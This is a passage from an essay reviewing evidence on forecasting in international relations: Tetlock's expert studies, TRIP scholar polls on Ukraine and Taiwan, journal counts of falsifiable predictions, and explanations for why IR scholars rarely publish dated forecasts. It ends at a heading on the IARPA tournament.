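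The chimpanzee in Tetlock's comparison is also harder to beat than random guessing. It gives each of the three answers a probability of one third, so it never makes a confident mistake, and its Brier score, averaged over the three answers, is always 0.22. A chimpanzee that picked one answer at random and gave it a probability of 100% would average 0.44, which is twice as bad. If an expert gives 80% to one answer and 10% to each of the others, the expert scores 0.02 when the favoured outcome occurs and about 0.49 when it doesn't. The expert must therefore be right about 57% of the time to match the chimpanzee, although a random pick would be right only 33% of the time. An expert who knows a good deal about a country can still score worse than the chimpanzee by being overconfident.

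Bryan Caplan, an economist, objected that the design also made random guessing look better by leaving out silly answers, such as GDP growth of a million per cent, which experts would easily have rejected. Collins points out that Tetlock also tested Berkeley undergraduates, who did far worse than the experts, and that accounts of the book rarely mention this comparison. Among the experts, though, years of experience made no clear difference, and specialists had trouble outperforming experts from other fields. Gardner and Tetlock think that knowledge stops improving forecasts at about the level of an attentive reader of *The Economist*.

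The comparison with simple extrapolation, a rule that automatically predicts more of the same, is more damaging to the experts. The average expert did slightly worse than such rules, and formal statistical models did better than both the rules and all the experts. An expert who does worse than chance may only be overconfident, but one who does worse than extrapolation would have been more accurate by predicting that the recent past would continue.

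This finding and the failure of 1989 involve opposite errors, although people often mention them together as if they taught the same thing. The experts of 1989 went wrong by expecting continuity, whereas on Tetlock's questions, which looked one to five years ahead, the average expert was less accurate than a rule that always predicts continuity. The useful lesson is about how much confidence to have in any predicted departure from the trend, because simply expecting more change, or less, would not correct both errors.

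### Hedgehogs, foxes and their excuses

Some experts did much better than others. Their style of thinking explained the gap, while their politics and qualifications did not. Tetlock described two styles, using a contrast borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs, who know one big thing, apply a favourite idea everywhere, keep adding reasons for a conclusion and are quick to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes, who know many small things, draw on several traditions and say "however" more often. Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing by a clear margin. Foxes beat it and sometimes beat extrapolation, though not by much.

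Hedgehogs did worst on long-term forecasts within their own speciality, where one would expect theorists to do well. In the book's opening chapter, *Quantifying the Unquantifiable* (Tetlock, 2005), Tetlock noted the irony that science values the hedgehog's habit of reducing messy events to something simple. Structural realism is perhaps the clearest example of this habit in IR. Tetlock also found that experts' accuracy did not depend on their academic school of thought, so a realist could presumably be a fox. Television also favours hedgehogs, and the experts with the most media exposure tended to be less accurate than their lesser-known colleagues.

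Part of the foxes' advantage came from changing their minds. Before an outcome was known, Tetlock asked experts how likely it was if their own view of the world was right, and how likely if a rival view was right. Bayes' rule then gives how much each expert should revise their beliefs after being surprised. Foxes made about 59% of the prescribed revision and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs revised in the wrong direction.

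The hedgehogs' errors partly cancelled out because they held opposite big ideas. The average of their forecasts beat about 95% of individual hedgehogs and was roughly as accurate as the average of the foxes' forecasts, which beat about 70% of individual foxes. A discipline full of single-minded theorists could therefore forecast respectably as a group if someone averaged their probabilities.

In 2000, Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber proposed that IR scholars write scenarios instead of making point predictions. One of Tetlock's exercises suggests a risk in this approach. He asked experts whether Canada would break up, then asked again with the future split into many branches, which combined separatist election victories, referendum results, economic downturns and degrees of acrimony. The probabilities should add up to 1 either way. With the branches they added up to 1.58 on average, because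 each detailed story seemed plausible on its own. Foxes, the experts best suited to imagining many futures, were misled the most, with an average total of 2.09. When they then scaled their numbers back to a total of 1, their forecasts were no better than the hedgehogs'. Scenarios may still help analysts notice early signs of change.

Experts whose forecasts failed had several defences. Many said that they had almost been right, though hardly anyone applied the same reasoning to a rival whose predicted event had almost failed to happen. Others said that they had made the right mistake, because overestimating a threat was safer than missing it. Some said that the trend was real and needed more time, but they believed in incompatible trends, so only a few of them could be right. When Tetlock adjusted the scores to allow for these defences, the gap between hedgehogs and foxes remained. Many experts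 also remembered giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.

According to Collins, experts who had thought themselves good forecasters at the start of the study sounded by the end like radical sceptics about forecasting itself. This is the closest the study comes to showing how forecasting aversion begins, and it suggests that the cause has little to do with methodology, since people who have just scored badly have a motive for deciding that the test is meaningless. Sceptics need not have this motive, however, as Waltz doubted forecasting long before anyone scored experts' predictions.

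Some reviewers also warned Tetlock that good political judgement was too subjective a topic for scientific study. He does not say whether they were IR scholars or whether they were reviewing for a journal.

### Forecasts twenty-five years ahead

Some of Tetlock's questions took until 2022 to resolve. In 1988 and 1997 he asked groups of people which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with a test explosion within five, ten and twenty-five years. In 1997 he also asked which borders would change through secession, force or negotiation. The 1988 group had thirteen people, including four specialists in nuclear weapons. The 1997 group had thirty-four, including eleven nuclear specialists and nine specialists in secession and border disputes.

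The nuclear specialists forecast proliferation better than the other forecasters did. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons in the period, and the specialists gave such cases higher probabilities. When they put the chance of a country going nuclear above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, against 45% for the others. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.034, compared with 0.057. Both groups were well calibrated, so almost all of the difference came from discrimination, meaning how well they separated countries that went nuclear from those that did not. The specialists also beat a rule that gave every country the true average rate of proliferation, which nobody could have known in advance.

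Specialists in borders had no such advantage. They scored 0.097 and the others 0.092, a difference too small to be meaningful. Nine of the forty possible border changes occurred within twenty-five years, including changes to Russia's borders with Georgia and Ukraine. Both groups' probabilities were too low on average, most clearly over the first five years.

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that they chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a better chance. The samples were tiny, and participants spent about a minute on each country. The scale moved in steps of 10%, so people rounded most small risks down to zero. The results are still evidence against the claim that forecasting decades ahead is impossible in principle, because a single area in which specialists can do it is enough to refute that claim. But they reveal little about how common such areas are.

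Another question shows how a good record can depend on the single event that matters most. In 1997 the nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear weapon being used in combat within ten years at 5% on average, and the others put it at 13%. No such attack took place, so the specialists scored better. If one had, both groups would have scored terribly, but the specialists would have done worse, with 0.85 against 0.73 for the others.

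### An audit of IR theory after the Cold War

While Tetlock scored people, *Evaluating IR's Crystal Balls* (2003), a paper from Ohio State University's Mershon Center, scored theories, using a set of articles in which scholars had described the world they expected after the fall of the Berlin Wall. It compared neorealism, the structural realism associated with Waltz and Mearsheimer, with constructivism, which stresses how ideas and norms shape states' behavior. Scholars in the two schools disagreed over whether other states would balance against the United States, whether several great powers would soon emerge and how much conflict there would be. The paper found that, after fourteen years, the constructivists had been more accurate on all three.

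On the first two points, that seems an accurate description of 2003. The United States was still the only superpower, and no alliance of great powers had formed to contain it. But neorealists, including Waltz, had rarely said when their predictions would come true. A neorealist could say in 2003 that balancing against the United States was merely late, and could point today to the growth of Chinese power and to Russia's war in Ukraine. The audit's results could therefore only be provisional. The constructivists' lead over the neorealists also depended on the audit covering a period of calm between great powers, when a theory that predicts trouble tends to look wrong.

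### Scholars asked about Crimea

The Teaching, Research, and International Policy (TRIP) project at the College of William & Mary has polled international relations (IR) scholars about current events, often before anyone knew how they would turn out. TRIP's *Snap Poll 1 topline* says the purpose is to tell policymakers and the public what experts think. It gives the example of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which IR scholars overwhelmingly thought was a bad idea, though their consensus played no part in the public debate.

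Ukraine's president fled Kyiv in February 2014 after months of protest. From the evening of 24 February through 27 February, TRIP asked scholars whether Russian military forces would intervene in response to the crisis. Only 14% of the 905 who answered said yes. On 28 February, Russian forces controlled the airport at Sevastopol, in Crimea. An IR scholar who analysed the data for the website Good Authority, and who had also been wrong, noted that pundits were still ruling out an intervention while Russian troops were slipping into the country.

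Scholars who studied Russia, Eastern Europe or international security were slightly more likely than others to expect the intervention. Those at the 25 most prestigious institutions were the least likely to expect it, which resembles Tetlock's finding about famous experts. Scholars who belonged to no school of thought did best, closely followed by realists. Liberals, who stress trade, institutions and shared rules, did badly and tended to answer with a firm no. Constructivists also did badly, but many of them chose "don't know". In a regression that controlled for the other characteristics, only working at a top institution and being a liberal had a large and robust effect.

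The school that had come out ahead in the audit of 2003 was near the bottom eleven years later. Neither result is strong evidence about which theory is right. The Good Authority analysis pointed out that a group that always expects armed intervention would have looked very accurate in February 2014. One poll isn't enough to tell such a group from people with good judgement.

The 14% is also easy to misread as a probability. It is the share of scholars who chose "yes", presumably because they thought intervention more likely than not, and it is consistent with very different average forecasts. Suppose that those who said yes put the chance at 60%. If everyone else put it at 40%, the average forecast was about 43%, which would get a Brier score of 0.33, a poor result. If everyone else put it at 5%, the average was about 13%, which would get 0.76, a very poor one.

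### The winter of 2021–22

TRIP asked about Ukraine again between 16 December 2021 and 31 January 2022, while Russia was massing troops near the border. This time the question had a one-year deadline. It asked whether Russia would use military force against Ukrainian forces or against parts of Ukraine where it was not already operating. Among the 362 scholars who had answered by 27 January, 56% said yes, 20% said no and 24% did not know (Common Dreams, 2022). *TRIP Snap Poll 16 Report* (Hendrix, Macdonald and colleagues, 2022), published that February, gave almost the same percentages for the final 378 respondents. Russia invaded on 24 February.

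Nearly three in four of the scholars who gave a definite answer were right. They had more evidence than in 2014, since more than 100,000 Russian troops were near the border and President Biden had publicly predicted an attack. The poll also stayed open for over six weeks as the crisis worsened, so scholars who answered at the end had much more information than those who answered before Christmas.

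A more serious difficulty, raised by the blog Marginal Revolution in *Data on IR scholars and their views on Russia/Ukraine*, is that the question did not mention a full-scale invasion. A scholar who expected only a few weeks of shelling in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russia had backed separatists since 2014, could correctly have answered yes. The 56% is therefore an upper limit on the share who thought an invasion on the scale of February 2022 was more likely than not, and the true share may have been far lower.

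TRIP put a matching question about Taiwan to the other half of its sample. 11% expected China to use force against the island within a year, 69% did not, and China did not attack. TRIP assigned 760 scholars to one question or the other, and 557 (73%) answered yes or no, although they could have skipped the question or said that they did not know. This suggests that most of them had no deep personal aversion to forecasting. But TRIP publishes only totals, so a wrong answer could not hurt a scholar's reputation. About 84% of the 4,798 scholars whom TRIP contacted did not take part, and some of them may have declined because they strongly dislike such questions.

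### Hits, misses and confidence

Two student research assistants at TRIP reviewed the older polls. Scanlon (2019), in *A Look Back at Past Predictions*, and Donovan (2019), in *Scholarly (Over)confidence and Global Predictions*, both found forecasts that had come true. The table lists three of these forecasts along with the Russian and Taiwanese questions. Its last column gives the result for a rule that always predicts no change.

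| Question | Scholars' answers | Outcome | Was "no change" right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will Russia intervene in Ukraine? (February 2014) | 14% yes | It did | No |
| Will Greece still use the euro in a year? (2015) | 65% yes | It did | Yes |
| How likely is a violent confrontation in the South China Sea within five years? (2015) | 72% put it at 5 out of 10 or lower | None between the US and China by February 2019 | Yes |
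| Will the US keep up its military aid to Egypt? (Obama's second term) | 61% yes | It did | Yes |
| Will Russia use force in Ukraine within a year? (2021–22) | 56% yes | It invaded | No |
| Will China use force against Taiwan within a year? (2021–22) | 69% no | It did not | Yes |

Most of the scholars' successes were forecasts of continuity. Their prevailing view was right on one more of these six questions than the "no change" rule, and the Russian question of 2021–22 made the difference. Six questions are far too few to rank forecasters, and Scanlon and Donovan chose clear hits and misses rather than drawing a sample. Still, the pattern looks similar to Tetlock's finding that extrapolation was hard to beat. The South China Sea result is also a weak success, because the 72% includes any scholar who gave a clash an even chance.

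The two assistants disagreed about one forecast. In 2015, 64% of scholars expected Iran to honour its commitments on inspections under the new nuclear agreement. In February 2019, Scanlon listed this as a miss because Iran had refused to let inspectors into military sites. Four months later, Donovan listed it as a hit because the International Atomic Energy Agency still found Iran in compliance. Scanlon also counted as a miss the expectation, held by 71% of scholars, that Syria would give up its chemical weapons. The last of the weapons Syria had declared left the country in June 2014, a week before the deadline, but chemical attacks continued. Since two colleagues in the same office scored the Iran forecast in opposite ways, scholars have some reason to worry about how strangers will score theirs.

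Donovan also looked at scholars' confidence in their forecasts. TRIP had asked them how likely the United States was to go to war with each of China, Russia and North Korea in the next ten years, and how confident they were in each answer. Their average confidence was 6 out of 10 or higher in 58% of cases. Scholars with the most extreme forecasts were the most confident. Ten of the eleven who saw no chance of war with any of the three countries were more confident than not, as were nine of the ten who put the average chance above 80%, though at least one of these two groups must be badly wrong.

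Donovan calls this confidence unjustified, which seems right for the extremes but is less clear for the 58%. Someone who puts the chance of war at 10% and is fairly confident in that number may be making a sensible judgement, and nobody can check it until the ten years are over. Confidence was higher still in the winter of 2021–22, when some 66% of those asked about Russia and 76% of those asked about Taiwan rated theirs at 6 or more. Scholars were more confident about the question that more of them got right, which is mildly encouraging. Hendrix and colleagues do not break the ratings down by answer, so it is unknown whether the scholars who ruled out a Russian attack were as sure as those who expected one.

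### Why prominent analysts thought Russia would not invade

The experts who published their views that winter seem to have done worse than the scholars who answered TRIP's poll. *Utility-based predictions of military escalation* (Driedger and Polianskii, 2023) reviews forecasts by academics and think-tank analysts from late 2021 until the invasion, and finds that most of them considered a full-scale attack improbable, as Driedger and Polianskii had themselves. This does not necessarily conflict with the poll, because the paper covers prominent, mostly English-language commentary, not a random sample, and concerns an all-out invasion, whereas TRIP had asked about any new use of force.

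Most of the mistaken forecasts were based on the assumption that leaders choose the policy whose expected benefits most exceed its costs. The forecasters expected an invasion of Ukraine to bring heavy casualties, a hostile occupied population, severe sanctions and isolation, all of which would endanger Vladimir Putin's hold on power. They thought Putin had plenty of information pointing to this, so he would probably not invade. Frederick Kagan and colleagues at the Institute for the Study of War examined the risks in detail and concluded that he was "very unlikely to launch an invasion". Harlan Ullman of the Atlantic Council wrote that Putin knew the costs to Russia and to himself would be high, possibly too high to bear.

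The analysts were right about the costs but, according to Driedger and Polianskii, misjudged how Putin's government would weigh them. The government had become more willing to take risks. Driedger's later research finds that it accepted greater dangers with each attack, on Georgia in 2008, on Crimea and eastern Ukraine from 2014, and on the whole of Ukraine in 2022. The government was also overconfident, as officials told their superiors what they wanted to hear and the leadership underestimated Ukrainian resistance and Western resolve. Russia had not moved its foreign reserves out of reach before the war, and its foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said afterwards that nobody could have predicted such sanctions.

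These factors can be fitted into the same calculation of costs and benefits, so Driedger and Polianskii blame the evidence that analysts had most readily to hand, not that way of reasoning as such. Good research had shown that Russia's rulers cared about their wealth and their survival in office, and that Russia often preferred covert or limited operations to open war, all of which suggested restraint. Nobody had yet measured how Russia's tolerance of risk was changing, and earlier signs of recklessness, such as the poisoning of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England, could also be read as calculated boldness. Analysts took the lack of evidence of miscalculation as a sign that Russia would not miscalculate.

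The account is persuasive about what people overlooked, but like Wohlforth's defence of realism, it relies on hindsight. It is easy to see a taste for risk in a government that has just taken an enormous risk. If Russia had stopped at threats, the same record from Georgia onwards would have looked like a series of limited operations by a careful government, which is how several analysts read it in 2021.

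Driedger and Polianskii also found that the better forecasts considered several causes, spelled out their assumptions and were more guarded. The economist Sergei Guriev, for instance, thought an invasion unlikely but allowed that Putin might see benefits that outsiders did not. They conclude that foxes had again outperformed hedgehogs. But their evidence comes from one event, whereas Tetlock's comes from thousands of forecasts, and after a surprise any guarded forecast looks better than a firm one. A forecaster who gave the invasion a 30% chance has a Brier score of 0.49, and one who gave it 5% has a worse score of 0.90. When Russia massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021, however, no invasion followed, and the forecaster who said 5% would have scored better.

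## How often journals publish forecasts and what is known about reviewers

The forecasts about Ukraine came from polls and public commentary, which are not peer reviewed. Peer-reviewed journals count for more in an academic career, so a dislike of forecasts within the discipline should show most clearly there. Two studies have counted the predictions that such journals publish.

### A count of predictions in twelve journals

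In 2000 Bernstein, Lebow, Stein and Weber urged IR scholars to write scenarios about concrete situations. Two decades later Fomin and colleagues made the first count of forecasts in journals to check whether scholars had taken the advice. Most of the eighteen researchers worked at MGIMO, the Russian foreign ministry's university in Moscow, and one was William Wohlforth, the defender of realism.

Fomin and colleagues added their own coding of predictions to a database of journal articles kept by TRIP, the project that polled scholars about Crimea and Ukraine. *Journal Article Database Codebook* (Maliniak, Peterson and colleagues, 2020) sets out the database's rules. TRIP includes every article from eight IR journals, among them *International Security* and *International Studies Quarterly*. From four general political science journals, such as the *American Political Science Review*, it takes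 only articles that involve relations across borders. Two coders separately read each article's abstract, introduction and conclusion and skim the rest, and a senior coder settles any disagreement.

They called an article predictive if its key findings included statements about the future. An article whose main result is that trade will continue to make wars less likely would qualify, but an article on the origins of alliances that closes with a guess about NATO would not. They divided the predictions in these articles into general and concrete ones.

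Fomin and colleagues found that a growing number of articles offered predictions, but the proportion with concrete ones stayed small. Even fewer described how events might unfold or specified a time period. The concrete predictions came mostly from a niche with specialised themes and aims. Scholars published more claims about how the world works and will go on working, so the journals did not become more hostile to claims about the future in general. But very few of the published claims could be refuted by a single event.

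A pilot study in Russian, *Академические практики прогнозирования в международных отношениях* (2018), by Fomin, Kokarev and colleagues, had already found much the same in 160 predictive articles from 2006 to 2015. It classed most of the forecasts as "weak", meaning that they extend a general theory or statistical model to the future, rather than "strong", meaning that they describe what particular actors might do in a particular situation. The predictive articles used much the same mix of methods and schools of thought as the rest of IR, with quantitative work the most common. This suggests that most of the articles came from ordinary researchers doing their usual statistical work, and that the growth was not due to a separate movement of forecasters.

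The 2021 count covers only twelve journals and no books or magazines. In the four general journals, TRIP's rules also exclude articles about civil wars with purely domestic causes, a subject many forecasters study. The count stops in 2014. Igor Istomin, also of MGIMO, reports that forecasts based on machine learning have multiplied since the 2010s in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, one of the twelve, so a count of more recent years might look different.

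### Twelve articles that could be proved wrong

Andrew Miller used the same data to find out how many of the predictions anyone could check. Of the 5,559 articles published between 1992 and 2014, Fomin and colleagues had coded 817 as predictive, and 27 of those predicted a specific event within a specific period. Miller read the 27 and judged that 12 contained at least one prediction that could be proved wrong.

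| Articles, 1992–2014 | Number | Share of all articles | Share of predictive articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| All IR articles | 5,559 | 100% | – |
| With a prediction as a key finding | 817 | 14.7% | 100% |
| Predicting a specific event in a specific period | 27 | 0.5% | 3.3% |
| With at least one prediction that could be proved wrong | 12 | 0.2% | 1.5% |

Twelve leading journals together published an article of the last kind about once every two years. Miller counted doubtful cases, so a stricter reader would have found fewer. But he looked only at the 27, and the definition covers only key findings, so both counts would have missed a dated forecast in an article's closing paragraph. So the figures are good evidence that hardly anyone publishes an article built around a forecast, but weaker evidence about forecasts made in passing.

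In the 12 articles, Miller found 23 predictions whose outcomes he could plausibly judge, and 18 of them (78%) were right. That sounds much better than the record of Tetlock's experts, but it probably overstates how good the scholars were at forecasting.

Miller himself points out that scholars may have picked easy cases. Coups are so rare that someone who predicted none in 23 countries over the next year would probably be right about at least 22 of them. Without a similar baseline for the 78%, we can't tell whether the scholars did better than a rule that always predicts no change.

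The sample is also small. Even if the 23 predictions were independent, 18 successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 58% to 90%. They were not independent, because there were about two per article, and predictions from the same theory tend to succeed or fail together.

Timing may matter too. In the 27 articles, the median predicted event was eight years after publication and the most distant was 78 years after. A prediction that something will happen within thirty years can come true in the fifth year but cannot fail until the thirtieth, so an early tally records successes sooner than failures. The reverse is true of predictions that something will not happen. I think the 78% is still fair evidence against the idea that IR journals published few forecasts because the ones they did publish kept proving embarrassing.

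### Miller's proposal to register predictions

Miller wants scholars to register their predictions in public. Many social scientists already register experiments by posting a plan before they collect the data, so that they cannot quietly change the hypothesis to fit the result. They normally publish once the results are in. Under Miller's scheme, scholars would publish their predictions first, even if the outcome is years away.

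The scholar first lists as many of the cases covered by the theory as possible, to avoid choosing only the easy ones. For each case, the scholar records the current values of the theory's causes, the predicted outcome and the period in which it should occur. The scholar posts all of this on a public site that logs every later change. When the period ends, the scholar or anyone else applies a scoring rule chosen in advance, such as a count of successes or a Brier score, and compares the result with a baseline. Miller suggests using a rival theory, a large language model's predictions or a coin toss as the baseline. If a prediction fails, the scholar may revise, keep or drop the theory, but the failure stays on the record.

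Such a register would have settled some of the argument over the neorealists. If they had listed the major powers in 1993 and stated which would ally against the United States by 2003, nobody could have said in 2003 that balancing was merely late.

Under one of Miller's rules, a case counts neither for nor against a theory if a cause takes a different value from the one registered. This deals with the worry that governments might act on a prediction and so prevent it from coming true, and it is reasonable if the aim is to test the theory. But it makes the exercise a test of conditional claims. Russett's 1981 argument about Soviet liberalisation might have passed such a test without giving a government an estimate of how likely liberalisation was, so a register of theories would not replace a record of forecasts.

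Miller expects that a better chance of publication would be the strongest incentive to register, and suggests that editors encourage registration when a manuscript claims that its theory has predictive power. Some such incentive seems necessary because, with a median wait of eight years, many young scholars would come up for tenure before knowing whether they had been right.

### What rejected manuscripts would show

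Finding out whether reviewers penalise forecasts would require access to the rejected manuscripts. *Does Peer Review Identify the Best Papers?* reports that in 2014 *International Studies Quarterly* accepted 8.9% of submissions and its editors rejected 46.2% without sending them to reviewers. Most of the remaining 45% or so were presumably rejected after review. The *American Journal of Political Science* accepted a similar share, 9.6%, but its editors rejected only 20.7% without review. If journals do penalise forecasts, editors may be responsible at some and reviewers at others.

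Some arithmetic shows why the published share cannot settle the matter. Let $s$ be the share of submitted manuscripts built around a dated forecast, $p$ the share of published ones, and $r$ the acceptance rate for forecasts divided by the rate for everything else. Then

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = r \cdot \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

By Miller's figures, forecasts make up about 0.5% of published articles ($p$). If journals accept forecasts at the same rate as other work ($r = 1$), forecasts also make up 0.5% of submissions. If forecasts are only a tenth as likely to be accepted ($r = 0.1$), they make up almost 5% of submissions. The publication count alone can't distinguish between these two cases.

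They imply very different numbers of rejected submissions. Suppose all twelve journals accepted about 9% of ordinary manuscripts throughout the period. With no bias, 27 published articles would imply some 300 submissions. With the tenfold penalty, they would imply about 3,000, although scholars who tried several journals would be counted more than once. It would be slightly odd for so many rejections to have produced so few complaints. But a milder penalty could easily have gone unnoticed, and so could a reviewer's request to cut the forecast and keep the rest, since an author who complies gets published and has little reason to complain.

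No editor's statement, author guideline or published referee report appears to show an IR journal penalising a manuscript for making a forecast. The belief that reviewers do this rests on inference and a few remarks by people in the field. The only relevant referee comment in print is the question that James Lee Ray and Bruce Russett quoted in 1996, and that reviewer was doubting a claim of past success, not objecting to a new forecast.

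Scholars seem willing to make predictions where there are no reviewers. Miller searched the Twitter accounts of 82 political scientists who work on security or Europe and found 96 posts from between 1 January and 23 February 2022 with predictive content about a Russian invasion of Ukraine. About 43 were direct predictions, and another 25 or so implied a prediction by recommending or assessing policies. John Mearsheimer told a lecture audience in 2015 that Ukraine was "going to get wrecked", and the video has had more than 29 million views.

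This could be because reviewers keep forecasts out of journals, or because scholars prefer to comment on a crisis while it is happening. Mearsheimer did not name a date even without reviewers. Miller sorted the Twitter posts by type but did not report how many could be proved wrong, so we cannot tell from these results whether forecasts get more precise when nobody reviews them.

### What advocates of forecasting say

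In *Can We Predict Politics?* (2016), Michael Ward, who built statistical models of political crises at Duke University, complained that security studies had too many theories and too few predictions. He wrote that articles in the field are expected to have a section on theory, and that the more empirical studies are "pilloried for weak or absent theory". If reviewers are among these critics, they would object to a forecast from a model that explains little. But their objection would be to the missing explanation, and they might object equally to a purely descriptive article about the past.

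Ward gives one example of a forecast that was hard to publish. Claudio Cioffi-Revilla predicted the likely size and length of the first Iraq War, and Ward remarks that the article "took a while to get published". The delay was probably a matter of months, which is quick for academic publishing. Ward dates the article to 1996, but the volume of the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* that he cites is from 1991, and the war was fought early that year.

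Gleditsch also told the International Studies Association that grant applications focused on predictions about the future "tend to have a particularly hard time". This is the most direct statement by a senior IR scholar that evaluators mark forecasting down. He gave no success rates, and he was talking about funding panels rather than journals, although many of the same people serve on both. An applicant who proposes to forecast the next ten years also has a practical problem, because the grant will end before the results arrive.

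*This Research has Important Policy Implications…* (Gleditsch, 2023) describes a pressure in the other direction, which is that reviewers sometimes ask for policy implications, and these are themselves predictions. Gleditsch's example is an article on migration and terrorism whose statistical work he admires. It found that migration is linked to a higher risk of terrorism only when the migrants come from countries with active conflict, and it recommended serious efforts to reduce violence in those countries. Gleditsch objects that this names a goal without showing that any available policy would reach it. He suspects the recommendation may be there because a reviewer asked for it.

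If he is right, some reviewers want statements about the future, as long as they are too vague for anyone to score. That would fit the count by Fomin and colleagues fairly well. But this is again one scholar's impression, and for that article it is a guess.

Philip Schrodt, another builder of conflict models, was the harshest of the three. In *Comments on Forecasting Conflict* (2014), he joked to an audience that academic work appears three to five years late, after the review process has eliminated all the interesting results. He was contrasting academic statistics in general with forecasting, and did not describe a reviewer who had turned a forecast down.

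All three men wanted more forecasting and had spent years doing it. Their accounts are also not fully independent, since Ward supervised Gleditsch's doctoral work, the two published together, and Gleditsch dedicated his address to Ward's memory. The accounts are useful for understanding what it is like to do this work in IR, but if reviewers rejected a scholar's manuscript for some other reason, the scholar could sincerely remember it the same way.

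### Whether the dates fit 1989

If the failure to foresee the end of the Cold War had discouraged scholars from forecasting, there should have been more forecasting before 1989 than after. Scholars did produce a burst of it in the 1970s. Starting as a graduate student at Stanford in the mid-1960s, Jeffrey Milstein assembled figures on troops, bombing sorties, casualties and defectors in Vietnam and used them to simulate how the war might escalate. His book came out in 1974. The same year, Nazli Choucri published an article on the problems and prospects of forecasting in IR, and in 1978 she and Thomas Robinson published a volume on the subject.

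Forecasts then became less common. Ward lists five efforts to forecast conflict from the 1970s, two from the 1980s and three from the 1990s, though he does not present the list as complete. One of the 1980s efforts, published by Ted Gurr and Mark Lichbach in 1986, predicted protests and deaths in ten countries for 1971–75. They used earlier data to make the predictions, which is a proper test of their theory, but the outcomes were by then more than ten years old. Ward writes that most of this line of research was later lost or abandoned.

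So the decline came before the Berlin Wall fell. Gleditsch dates the first sustained attempts to forecast conflict risks across the world to the early 1990s, which is even harder to reconcile with the story about 1989. Doubts about prediction also long predate the end of the Cold War. Istomin traces them to Hans Morgenthau, who argued in the 1940s that incomplete information and human free will were obstacles to it.

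The journal counts cannot support the theory, because they begin in 1992 and allow no comparison with earlier years. TRIP's database goes back to 1980, and the release that ends in 2014 holds 7,792 articles, roughly 2,200 of them from before 1992. Researchers could code these, but at the later rate about eleven would contain a dated event, so only a large change could be distinguished from chance. In the existing count, the share of concrete predictions stayed flat for more than two decades while scholars who had built their careers during the Cold War were retiring. If a memory had been holding the share down, the share should have risen as that memory faded.

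A narrower version of the theory could still be true, in which scholars learned from 1989 to avoid concrete predictions in particular and taught their students to do the same. Nobody has shown this, and scholars who explain their doubts about prediction in print tend to give other reasons. Jarrod Hayes, an IR scholar who took part in one of Tetlock's later forecasting projects, wrote on the blog Duck of Minerva that prediction remains an ideal in the field but may largely have to "go out the window". He did not mention 1989 and argued instead that statistical models in IR explain little of the variation in outcomes, that structural theories predict only vague patterns, and that even the best forecasters are accurate only in the near term.

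Ward's two-word explanation for the sparse record is "Kenneth Waltz", so he does not blame 1989 either. The dates fit this explanation better, since Waltz's book, which argued that theories should explain and need not forecast, came out in 1979, just as the first wave was ending.

Waltz alone is unlikely to have had so much power over what journals accepted. The Russian pilot study, summarising TRIP's earlier results, reports that realist articles never made up more than 15% of the total between 1980 and 2007, and that liberal ones were always more common. But scholars estimated the realist share at 28% to 39%, so Waltz's school may have shaped what they thought the field expected of them. Waltz could also have influenced people who rejected realism but liked his view of theory. Istomin (2024), in *Not Everyone Will Be Taken into the Future?*, finds the same scepticism well beyond Waltz: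 much normative and interpretive work fits poorly with prediction, and even scholars who want to explain events often believe that social life is unpredictable in principle.

### Incentives, evidence and delay

Another explanation for the shortage of forecasts is the preference for causal designs. To show that military service changes people's politics, for example, a scholar might look for a draft lottery, which sent some young men to war and kept others at home for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Studies of this type find a chance event in the past and trace its effects. Gleditsch says that current trends favour them and that they are a good route into prestigious journals. Forecasters, however, have to make predictions whether or not a suitable chance event has occurred. The preference for causal designs probably explains some of the recent shortage, but dated forecasts were already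 rare in the 1990s, mostly before these designs became fashionable.

The lopsided penalty for error would apply in any decade. Suppose a scholar gains $g$ in reputation from a correct forecast, loses $l$ from a wrong one, and is right with probability $q$. Forecasting improves the scholar's reputation on average only if $qg > (1-q)l$. With the record of 18 out of 23 in Miller's sample, the loss from a wrong forecast must be less than 3.6 times the gain from a correct one. For someone who is right half the time, the loss must be smaller than the gain. Scholars can avoid the problem by making vague predictions, because they can then claim a success and need never admit a failure.

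Miller raises this argument and replies that the same imbalance exists for ordinary tests of theories, which have nevertheless become much more rigorous. The comparison is encouraging but not exact, because scholars can usually leave a failed statistical test unpublished, while the failure of a published forecast is public.

Scholars may also gain little from being right. In Cato Unbound's *Who Cares About Forecast Accuracy?* (2011), the economist Robin Hanson argued that academics gain much more from showing mastery of impressive tools than from accurate forecasts, because students, patrons and journalists want to associate with impressive people. This would explain Miller's observation that scholars rarely check published predictions systematically. If Hanson is right, the shortage of forecasts is common to universities in general, not specific to IR.

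Finally, forecasts are harder for reviewers to check than explanations of past events. If a manuscript explains why a past war began, a reviewer can look at the documents or rerun the statistics, but the evidence needed to settle a forecast of a 30% chance of war in the next five years doesn't exist yet. Even a reviewer with no dislike of forecasts might therefore hesitate to recommend publishing one. Gleditsch, though enthusiastic about forecasting, calls it good advice to steer students towards projects they can test on existing data.

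Reviewers can judge forecasts from statistical models more easily, because they can see how well a model predicts past cases that were not used to build it, a test Ward recommends. A forecast based on a scholar's own judgement seldom comes with such a track record. Reviewers who apply the same standard of evidence to both could therefore accept forecasts from models and reject those from scholars.

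Review also takes time, and a forecast, unlike an explanation, can be out of date by the time it is published. Cioffi-Revilla's article appeared in the third issue of its year, months after the war it was about had ended. A prediction about the next election or the next six months of a crisis would usually be published too late as well, even if the reviewers liked it. The long horizons in Miller's sample may partly reflect this, since a forecast for eight years ahead still has most of that period left to run after a year or two of review.

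## What forecasting tournaments found and how far the discipline has adopted them

Forecasting tournaments produce the track records that most scholars' forecasts lack. Many people give probabilities on the same questions, each question has a fixed date, and the organisers score everyone once the outcomes are known. The best-known tournament on world politics came from the American intelligence agencies, which have to make forecasts whether or not scholars think forecasting is possible.

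### The IARPA tournament of 2011–15

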